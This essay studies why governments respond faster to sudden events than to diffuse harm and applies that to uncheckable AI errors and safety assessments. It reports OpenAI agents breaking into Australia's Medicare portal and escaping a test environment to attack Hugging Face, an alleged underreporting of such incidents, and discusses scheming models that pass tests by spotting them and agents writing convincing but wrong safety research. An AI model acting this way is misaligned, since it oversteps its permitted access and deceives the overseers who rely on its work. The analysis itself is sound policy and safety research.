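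Congress also acted in 2007, three years after the withdrawal. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act allowed the FDA to require new safety studies and changes to warning labels after a drug had gone on sale, and directed the agency to build a system for monitoring health records. The harm had been diffuse, but the withdrawal was a sudden public event, and senators held a hearing on it within two months.

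### A spreadsheet and a debt threshold

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that, since 1946, advanced economies with public debt above 90% of annual national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. The result received a great deal of attention because governments had borrowed heavily during the 2008 financial crisis and were deciding how quickly to cut spending. The paper appeared in a conference issue of a leading journal, which did not put such papers through its normal peer review.

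Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it. He and two of his professors then published *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), which identified three main problems:

- A formula left out the first five of the 20 countries in alphabetical order, from Australia to Denmark. This lowered the average for high-debt countries by about 0.3 percentage points.
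- The calculation omitted some years just after the Second World War in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt and mostly grew well.
- Each country counted equally, however many years it had spent above the threshold.

The omissions made the weighting matter much more. Seven countries remained in the high-debt group. The United Kingdom was in it for 19 years and grew by an average of 2.4% a year. New Zealand was included only for 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, but that one year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19. Without New Zealand, the group's average growth would have been about 1.2%.

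When Herndon and his colleagues used all the data and counted each year equally, they got average growth of 2.2% for countries with debt above 90% of GDP and 3.2% for those with debt between 60% and 90%. Countries with high debt still grew more slowly, but growth no longer dropped suddenly at 90%.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting on the grounds that one country with a long period of debt could otherwise dominate the result. They also noted that their original paper gave a median growth rate of 1.6% for the same group. The missing rows were an error in a crisp task, and everyone accepted the correction, but the weighting was a judgement call about which economists can reasonably disagree.

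The harm is much more uncertain than the error, because no one can know what governments would have done without the paper. Paul Ryan, who chaired the US House budget committee, cited it to support his plan to cut spending, and the European Union's economics commissioner also referred to the 90% threshold. If the paper persuaded governments to cut sooner or deeper, many people may have lost their jobs because of it. But Greece had to cut because it could no longer borrow, and Britain's Conservatives had wanted to reduce the deficit before the paper appeared in a journal. The economist Paul Krugman, a leading critic of the cuts, argued that politicians had seized on the paper to justify what they already wanted to do. Reinhart and Rogoff said they had not called for immediate austerity.

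No government set up an inquiry or compensated anyone. This is the closest of the four cases to the argument about AI, because a flawed analysis entered public debate and no one could identify its victims. People knew exactly what the mistake was, who had made it and when, but no one could establish what it had caused. The lack of a response may have been correct, because if the paper changed no decisions, there was nothing to compensate.

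### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. The following year, five workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Newspapers covered the deaths, several places banned the fuel and its manufacturer suspended sales. A government committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It warned that problems might appear after longer use and called for more research, but sales resumed.

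Governments therefore had a dramatic event almost immediately, and they responded to it. But the deaths drew attention to the danger of handling the concentrated compound in factories, while the larger harm came from the small amounts of lead that everyone breathed in from exhaust.

Lead damages children's brains, but a child who loses a few IQ points looks like any other child. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. The total is approximate because the researchers had to infer blood lead levels for the years before national surveys began, but the harm was very large, and it did not happen on any particular day.

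In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. Health was one reason, but leaded petrol also ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollution. Better evidence came from a national survey that measured lead in the blood of about 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. The average fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, and followed the fall in lead used in petrol. Few of the other changes in those years could explain why the two fell together so closely.

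The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits, but tightened them in 1982 after seeing this evidence. In 1985, the EPA ordered a cut in the lead content of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

Blood lead was a useful measure because it changed within weeks when exposure changed. Researchers relying on children's exam results or earnings would have had to wait many years and then separate the effect of lead from the effects of schools and family income. A blood test could also detect exposure even when no victim knew that anything was wrong.

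### What it took to find them

| | Time in use before exposure or action | What exposed the harm | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 20 years, to the judgment | Postmasters' lawsuit and Fujitsu's fault logs | Inquiry in 2020, law in 2024 |
| Vioxx | 5 years | A trial with a placebo group | Law in 2007 |
| Debt paper | 3 years | A student with the original spreadsheet | Nothing aimed at the error |
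| Leaded petrol | About 50 years, to the first US reduction order | Measurements of lead in blood | Limits from the 1970s, US road ban in 1996 |

How long it took to find the errors had little to do with how difficult they were to understand. Herndon got the spreadsheet he needed from its owners, while the Post Office spent years resisting postmasters who needed the fault logs. Some of the records no longer exist or were never complete. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025), 40 of the 944 records that prosecutors supplied for possible Horizon convictions had too little information for officials to trace the conviction.

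Records were not always enough to establish harm. The debate about Vioxx continued for four years because the first trial lacked the right comparison group, and a large study of health records did not resolve it. For leaded petrol, the fall in lead use allowed a comparison over time. The postmasters had neither a trial nor a survey, but they knew that they hadn't stolen anything. Someone with a bad filling or a slightly lower IQ doesn't know that they have been harmed, so diffuse harm from AI would produce fewer campaigners like the postmasters.

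The responses also differed. Parliament cleared the postmasters only after millions of people had watched a drama about them, whereas the EPA tightened its limits because of a national average that few voters had heard of. One likely reason is that the EPA already had the power to regulate petrol and a legal duty to protect health. Theories of political attention offer other explanations, but these cases show that slow harm can get a response, even if it comes decades late.

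### How AI errors could be harder to find

Human experts could judge the work in all four cases once they had the evidence. The experts for the postmasters and the Post Office agreed on some technical questions before the trial began, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). A graduate student could find the missing rows in a spreadsheet. Some of these errors were uncheckable for a postmaster or a family doctor, but some available expert could check each one. The cases are therefore useful evidence about how institutions respond to hidden harm, but almost no evidence about errors that no person could recognise.

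Horizon's errors also lasted partly because people who knew about them concealed them from the courts. If an AI system makes an unintended error that no one notices, there may be no engineer's note admitting that the problem has existed for years. But there may also be no one trying to hide the evidence, and an AI system can keep much fuller logs than a branch post office could. Whether such errors are easier or harder to find than Horizon's will depend on whether companies keep the logs and let outsiders see them.

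Any list of past cases also leaves out the harms that no one found, so these four can't show what share of slow harms eventually come to light. Investigators are still finding related harms. Some post offices used an earlier accounting program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that the advisory firm Kroll concluded only in 2024 that Capture was probably faulty too. In October 2026, the government announced an investigation into other software that postmasters had used before Horizon.

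## Why governments respond to events more readily than to slow damage

Governments eventually acted on Horizon, Vioxx and leaded petrol, so slow harm can get a political response. The claim about AI errors is that the response will usually come later, and be weaker, than it would after a sudden accident. That claim has five premises:

1. Governments can deal with only a few problems at a time, so a harm has to get their attention.
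2. A sudden, visible harm gets attention more easily than the same amount of harm spread over many people and years.
3. Politicians win more votes by responding to a harm that people can see than by preventing one.
4. Uncheckable errors mostly do slow, thinly spread harm.
5. Statistics, expert warnings and lawsuits don't make up for the lack of an event.

Governments clearly have limited attention, and the fourth premise is strongest in fields such as medicine and lending, for the reasons given earlier. The claims about attention and votes depend on political science research. Several AI incidents in 2026 can be used to test how much difference an event makes.

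### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave a widely used definition of a focusing event in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn about it at nearly the same time, which leaves the industry or agency responsible little time to prepare its own account. Groups that already wanted change can use the news to win support.

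Two incidents from the summer of 2026 fit this definition fairly well. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The hypothetical case of the faulty dental advice, which caused 10,000 extra failures among 10 million fillings, fits it badly.

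| | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach | Dental advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | About two and a half days | One morning | Extra failures over several years |
| Rare | OpenAI called it unprecedented | The first of its kind in Australia | Fillings fail every day |
| Harmful, or a sign of worse | Agents got into a company's servers | An agent got into a government system | Each failure looks normal |
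| Concentrated | One company | One agency | 10,000 people who don't know they have anything in common |
| Officials and public learn together | Roughly | No, OpenAI knew for about a month before it told the government | No one learns without a study |

The dental advice arguably did more harm than the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But the advice lacks a date and a recognisable group of victims. A study of failed fillings could provide some of this, because officials and the public would hear the result on the same day. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx had a similar effect. A slow harm can therefore produce an event, but only if someone discovers it.

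### Problems, policies and politics

Attention alone doesn't change the law. In the late 1970s, John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three largely independent processes. People come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve. Specialists develop policies, often years before there is any demand for them. Politics changes as elections bring in new leaders or the public mood shifts.

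Major change is most likely when all three line up, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Windows often close quickly, so it helps if someone has a proposal ready and is willing to put time and influence into it. Kingdon calls such a person a policy entrepreneur.

Kingdon's account supports the claim about AI errors less than it may seem to, because events are only one way for a problem to come to officials' attention. They also watch indicators, such as the number of road deaths, and hear complaints about existing programmes. Kingdon found that an event rarely puts an issue on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm something people already suspected or follow similar events.

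Even with all of these routes, uncheckable errors could still go unnoticed. An indicator helps only if someone is counting the right thing, and people who don't know that an error has harmed them won't complain about it. The remedies are also less attractive. A legislator can demand better security after a break-in. If a study finds slightly more failed fillings, she could require developers to keep records and to introduce new systems in a few regions first. Those measures would help researchers find the next error but do nothing for the people who already need new fillings.

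### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a "creeping crisis", which is nearly the opposite of a focusing event. It threatens a society's widely shared values or the systems that keep people alive. It develops over time and in different places, smaller events foreshadow it, and attention to it rises and falls. Authorities deal with only part of it or do too little.

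Crises generally have root causes, an incubation phase, an acute phase and an aftermath. A creeping crisis may incubate for years and continue after the acute phase. For AI errors, the root cause would be training and review that let convincing mistakes through, and the incubation phase would be the years in which latent errors build up. If the errors fail one at a time, as dental fillings do, there may never be an acute phase.

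Boin and colleagues point out that slow development should be an advantage, because it gives authorities time to act. But authorities may not recognise the early signs as parts of one problem. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Authorities can also deal with a symptom so well that people stop worrying about the cause. If a developer quickly corrects one piece of bad dental advice, few people may ask whether the same training process has produced others.

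The concept of a creeping crisis describes the worry well but is weak evidence for it. Its definition includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that a government handled well wouldn't count. It is also unclear whether AI errors threaten anything on this scale. One faulty rule about fillings doesn't, but thousands of such errors across medicine, science and public administration might.

### What voters reward

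Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) provides evidence about politicians' incentives. It compares federal spending on natural disasters with county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on disaster preparation.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of about $195 million a year on preparedness and about $3 billion a year on relief. The next dollar might save less than the average one, but it could save far less than $15 and still be worth spending.

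To see why voters might behave this way, suppose a governor has $1 million. If she spends it on flood defences, she might prevent $15 million of damage over the coming decades. That is $150 for each of 100,000 households, none of which will ever know which flood it avoided. If she waits for a flood and gives the money to 500 households, each gets $2,000 and knows who sent it. The voters needn't be foolish, because they can see that a payment arrived but can't easily tell whether the defences were worth building.

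Preventing AI errors would resemble disaster preparedness, since the benefits of both are invisible. But errors that no one can check would also remove the usual political reward for relief. A president knows whom to help after a hurricane, whereas in the dental case no one could tell which patients the advice had harmed.

This evidence is about American elections and natural disasters, so it may not apply to every kind of official. A drug regulator, for example, doesn't stand for election and may have a legal duty to act on small risks. The incentive problem is probably worst where a response needs a new law or budget.

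### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Of the government responses to AI incidents in 2026, Australia's is the easiest to trace to a cause. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages the government released. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

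OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox that receives security tips, and staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The breach led directly to a taskforce and a rapid government review. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all of the review's recommendations, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. A new regulator will evaluate models independently and be able to impose large penalties. Most of these measures still depend on parliament passing a bill. AWP's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker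 in die Pflicht* reports that there are 18 recommendations and that the government will probably introduce the bill in early 2027.

Parliament set up its own AI committee in August, before the government knew about the breach, so the breach can't have prompted that decision. But Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's first advice, in October, used the breach as evidence that Australia needed stronger safeguards. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the committee in person. This largely fits Kingdon's view that an event gives new force to people already working on a problem.

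The response was large compared with the harm. Albanese described the hack as minor, and the police opened no investigation because no one had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government was mostly reacting to what the breach revealed about AI agents. This supports the idea that the form of a harm can matter more to governments than its size.

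### The American response to the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Two days later, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The timing suggests a connection, but work on the bill had probably begun earlier, because two days is very little time to write one and find sponsors in both parties.

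The link is clearer for the Senate's inquiries in September. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, report that the Republican senator Josh Hawley began an investigation into the breach. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI questions about it, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). But Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence.

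At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted a planned bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already been pressing for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A day after Solender's report, Everett and Gold judged that Congress would almost certainly not act before the November elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

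California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI says he is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The Hugging Face attack prompted the suit, but the complaint also covers other incidents, including the one in Australia. No court has tested the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

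Even a sudden, well-documented failure may not become a focusing event if the only people who know about it keep quiet. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, the company knew of more than 53 incidents that it had not reported publicly. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they currently decide whether to report such breaches.

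The breach had not led to a new federal safety law by early December. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures. The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question covered both together, so the result can't show how many voters were thinking about rogue agents and how many about electricity bills.

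Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and mandatory incident reporting, but finds no consensus on which could become law. Democrats haven't even agreed on whether to create a special committee. John Hickenlooper, the senator who proposed one, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

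In Kingdon's terms, both countries had a problem and some policies, but only Australia had a government that wanted to act. If Congress passes a law in 2027, the election will have mattered at least as much as the breach.

### Responses to quieter failures

The 2026 incidents would be a better test if they could be compared with quiet AI errors that were equally harmful and well known. The closest examples are the errors in AI benchmarks described earlier, which Epoch AI and OpenAI dealt with themselves. No one had shown that those errors had injured anybody, so governments had little reason to step in.

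Lawsuits by American states are a stronger counterexample. When California sued over the Hugging Face attack, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They claim that it gave people dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached some users to kill themselves or others. The alleged harms affected many people at different times, and the states sued without waiting for a single large disaster.

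The lawsuits show that scattered harm can still get a response, but this seems to depend on whether people can recognise individual cases. Many of the alleged failures are easy to recognise. A family can read a transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide and see what is wrong with it. When an analysis leaves out blood readings it should have included, there is no such transcript to read.

### Acting before a disaster

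Some people who worry about AI think governments don't need a disaster to make them act. They argue that a single AI failure could kill everyone, including politicians, so a politician who believes this has a selfish reason to act early. Similarly, leaders took nuclear weapons seriously without waiting for an attack on their own country. On this view, politicians have been slow to act because they haven't understood the danger, and explaining it to them could be enough.

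There is some evidence that politicians and the public can take a risk seriously before a disaster happens. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and in early December he said that AI development should be considered a national emergency, although the catastrophe he wants to prevent has not occurred. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Sanders was speaking after a summer of highly publicised breaches, so it is hard to say how much of this concern would exist without them.

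The argument also applies mainly to catastrophes. A slightly higher failure rate in dental fillings won't make any politician fear for her life. The exception is an error in AI safety research, which could make a lethal system look safe to the people who should fear it. The researcher Wei Dai calls a safety problem illegible when decision-makers can't recognise it as unsolved.

Indicators are a better response to ordinary harm, as the blood survey was to leaded petrol. Scientists already suspected lead and knew how to measure it, whereas researchers looking for an uncheckable error may not know what to measure until they suspect a particular system.

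### Warning shots that change little

People in AI safety often call an incident a warning shot if it reveals a larger danger but stops short of catastrophe. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face attack. Nate Soares, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), doubts that such incidents would lead governments to act sensibly. He compares AI to biological research, noting that even COVID-19 had not persuaded governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

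Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments, arguing that one example isn't overwhelming evidence, since a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Others suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a harder case in which governments did fairly well. Another commenter recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. By that reasoning, AI would be hard to restrict because it is extremely profitable.

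Two of the commenters put numbers on their views. Eli Lifland asked how likely it was that warning shots would turn a disastrous future into a good one, and multiplied four guesses:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7%

The relevant chances are that a warning shot happens, that people working on AI safety have a good plan, that they have enough influence to carry it out, and that the plan makes the difference. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did, he put the chance of a major shift towards safety work at 80%, and the chance that that shift would be enough at 70%.

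If the Hugging Face attack counts as a warning shot, then one has already happened, and Lifland's figure rises only to about 0.9%, while Larsen's becomes 56%. Both were guessing quickly and answering somewhat different questions, but most of the gap comes from what they expected to happen after the incident.

Larsen and other commenters hoped that warning shots would influence AI companies more than governments. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI says it responded to the Hugging Face attack by isolating its test environments better, tightening limits on internet access and increasing monitoring. But according to California's complaint, another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem.

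In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that AI policy shouldn't depend on shocks. He expects near misses to get little attention. He also thinks some effects, such as a gradual loss of jobs, may not make headlines until it is too late to prevent them. In other cases, investigators may discover that AI was involved only after the public has lost interest. For example, a cyberattack might look like the work of a skilled criminal, so governments would tighten computer security and do nothing about AI.

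His prediction about near misses now looks too strong, since Australia promised a new regulator after a breach that did little damage. His point about late discovery is more convincing and especially relevant to uncheckable errors. Suppose a flaw in one AI system kills patients in many hospitals. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a software update. By the time anyone connects the deaths, officials may have already replaced the generators and closed the case. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that people must understand the risk beforehand to recognise a warning when it comes.

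Leicht also worries that a shock will focus attention on the wrong problem. He compares this to France strengthening the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that the German army went around in 1940. The responses in 2026 carry some of this risk. A kill switch is useful against an agent that is attacking someone, but no one would press it because of an error that no one had noticed, and a company can't report such an error either. Lau and colleagues report that a new group of more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, but this plan also assumes that someone can tell when they do.

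Some of the proposals could help with both kinds of problem. Independent experts inside an AI company might investigate breaches and also recheck old work without waiting for a disaster. Australia's regulator will evaluate models without waiting for one either, and its evaluators could test for subtle mistakes if the law lets them.

Governments sometimes act without a disaster, and a dramatic incident doesn't guarantee that they will act. But if an uncheckable error makes a common failure slightly more frequent, they will probably have almost nothing to act on until someone measures the harm and publishes the result. Even then, their response may depend on whether an agency already has the power to act or needs a new law. We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 how often such errors will occur, because someone noticed every one of those incidents.

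## Mistaken safety assessments and the choice between research and policy

AI companies rely on safety research when they decide whether to release a new system, and AI agents now do some of that research. An undetected error in the research could lead a company to release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe. How likely this is depends partly on what company leaders and governments do about the problems they can see.

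### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

Wei Dai described legible and illegible problems in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a LessWrong post from November 2025. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and see that no one has solved it. For example, a model that helps anyone who asks to build a biological weapon has a legible problem. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. Dai's argument goes roughly like this:

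1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or to let others release one, while they can see that a safety problem is unsolved.
2. They may well release a system if they can't see its unsolved problems, so those problems carry more of the risk.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait. The release comes sooner, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait.

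Suppose a company won't release a system until it has solved a legible problem, which will take five years. Other researchers are working on an illegible problem and have a 10% chance of solving it each year, so they have a 41% chance of solving it before the release. If the company hires more people and solves the legible problem in three years, that chance falls to 27%.

Several commenters doubted that leaders hold back systems with visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the company in the example would release its system in three years regardless, solving the legible problem by then would help and have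 no downside.

Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problem that would delay a release. This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the argument, which no longer counts against work on a visible problem that companies would ignore.

Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai accepts. When people only half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be the best way to make it clearer. Some legible problems may also have to be solved before less legible ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, who thought that aligning current models would build the skills needed for harder problems later.

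The post gives no examples of illegible problems, because Dai expected readers to dismiss any example as unreal. The lack of examples made some readers suspicious. One asked for a problem that had once seemed obscure but turned out to be important, and suggested that many neglected problems may be neglected for good reason.

Mistaken safety research can make a legible problem illegible. For example, suppose tests show that a model lies to its users, so its developer delays the release. An AI agent then designs a fix and writes a convincing but wrong report that it works. The model still lies in situations the tests don't cover, but the developer's leaders no longer see a reason to wait.

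### How ten sound papers can support a wrong conclusion

A company usually relies on more than one report to decide that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call the final judgement the "overall safety assessment". It combines all the evidence into an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, and it might be a formal document or just one person's opinion. They imagine each generation of agents helping to assess the next, so a mistake in one assessment could affect every later one.

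A useful safety assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company estimates a 1% risk of scheming for each of 100 systems, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. Researchers can't measure this directly, because it would be reckless to give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity, and then judge how informative each one is.

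They also have to combine the results, and they can get this wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a different test of a new system. A safe system always passes, and a scheming one passes a third of the time. Before the tests, researchers think there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and it then passes all ten.

If the tests are independent, each pass makes scheming three times less likely relative to safety. The odds that the system is scheming are then:

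1 : 3¹⁰ = 1 : 59,049

This is a risk of about 0.002%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption, that the system can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming system will behave well in every test. Imagine 2,000 cases like this one, half of them with a scheming system. All 1,000 safe systems pass every test, and so do the 100 scheming systems for which the assumption is false. The other 900 scheming systems almost never pass all ten. Of the roughly 1,100 systems with perfect results, 100 are scheming, so the risk is about 9%, which is more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

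| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9% |

Each paper could report its result accurately and mention the 10% doubt. But a reader who mistakes this one shared doubt for ten separate ones would put the risk at only about 0.01%.

Once the system has passed ten tests, another 90 of the same kind reduce the risk by almost nothing. Investigating the assumption behind the tests would be far more useful. If a study reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1%. Researchers could reduce the risk by about as much by basing five of the ten tests on a second, unrelated assumption that also had a 10% chance of being false.

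The 9% figure also depends on safe systems passing every test. If a safe system passed each test 90% of the time, about 350 of the 1,000 safe systems would pass all ten. The 100 scheming systems that could recognise the tests would still pass, so the risk would be about 22%.

These numbers are invented, and real dependencies are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources: AI agents with the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same methods and concepts. Some dependencies involve whole groups of papers, and comparing papers two at a time doesn't reveal them. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

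An agent could pick out a few key papers so that people had less to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping how the pieces of evidence in a safety case depend on each other, as engineers sometimes do. They also propose having an agent run a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much they had captured. Neither method would reveal an assumption that no one had thought to question.

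### Sudden damage and a missing warning

In most fields, people can correct a mistaken conclusion once it has caused trouble. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this won't work for a powerful AI system, because the company may release it before anyone finds the error, and the result could be catastrophic. Unlike the harm from the failed dental fillings, such damage could be sudden, enormous and easy to trace to its cause.

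Governments would then have an event to respond to, but it might come too late for them to do anything about it. No earlier, smaller failure would have shown them that the assessment was wrong.

Anthropic has had a milder experience of this kind. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't complete without exceeding its permissions. It also said that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

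A company that takes safety testing seriously can still miss a severe problem. This doesn't show that its evidence was correlated, and in this case the ordinary way of learning from mistakes worked, since the incidents revealed the problem and Anthropic improved its tests. The developer of a much more powerful system might not get the chance to correct such a mistake.

### Wrong research or scheming

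The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a January 2025 post, that mistaken alignment research is a more likely cause of disaster than deliberate sabotage. AI control is the study of safety measures that work even if an AI system is trying to defeat them.

Wentworth distinguishes early AI systems, which have roughly human ability and can greatly speed up research, from later superintelligence, which he considers much more dangerous. In his scenario, a company asks the early AI to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI produces what he calls slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance. No one can test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so the company convinces itself that it has a solution and goes ahead with building one.

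No one schemes in this story, which has many variations. The AI might flatter the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they ask it to attack its own proposal, it might give reassuring arguments with a subtle but fatal gap. Someone might even establish, correctly, that the AI isn't scheming, and take this as evidence that its research is right. Wentworth accepts that the chance of early AI systems scheming successfully may be between 2% and 20%, but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

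An AI system that does bad safety research may still do good enough research on making AI more powerful to help produce superintelligence, because the two kinds of research get different feedback. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can usually measure whether a change has made a model more capable. They can drop an idea that fails the test, whereas a bad safety idea may survive because no comparable test exists.

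Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that Wentworth had described the limits of control fairly. But he found the post very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research is useful in almost any future. He also counts getting useful work out of scheming AI systems as part of control research. He admitted that he had never published a detailed estimate of how much all this matters.

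Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not resolved it. Wentworth expects early scheming to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither has argued the point at length.

Even if Wentworth is right about which danger is larger, that doesn't settle where researchers should work. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster from early scheming and, if that doesn't happen, a 50% chance of disaster from mistaken alignment research. The chance of avoiding both is 45%. Eliminating the risk from scheming would raise it to 50%, and so would reducing the risk from mistaken research to about 44%. The better choice is whichever is easier, and nobody knows which that is.

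### Whether harder alignment makes policy easier

One hopeful argument is that the problem will partly correct itself. If alignment turns out to be very hard, AI systems will misbehave in ways everyone can see, which will alarm leaders and make strict policies easier to pass. Government responses to the 2026 breaches give this argument some support.

It works only if the difficulty of alignment leads to visible misbehaviour. If the difficulty leads to persuasive wrong answers instead, leaders will see much the same thing whether alignment is hard or easy.

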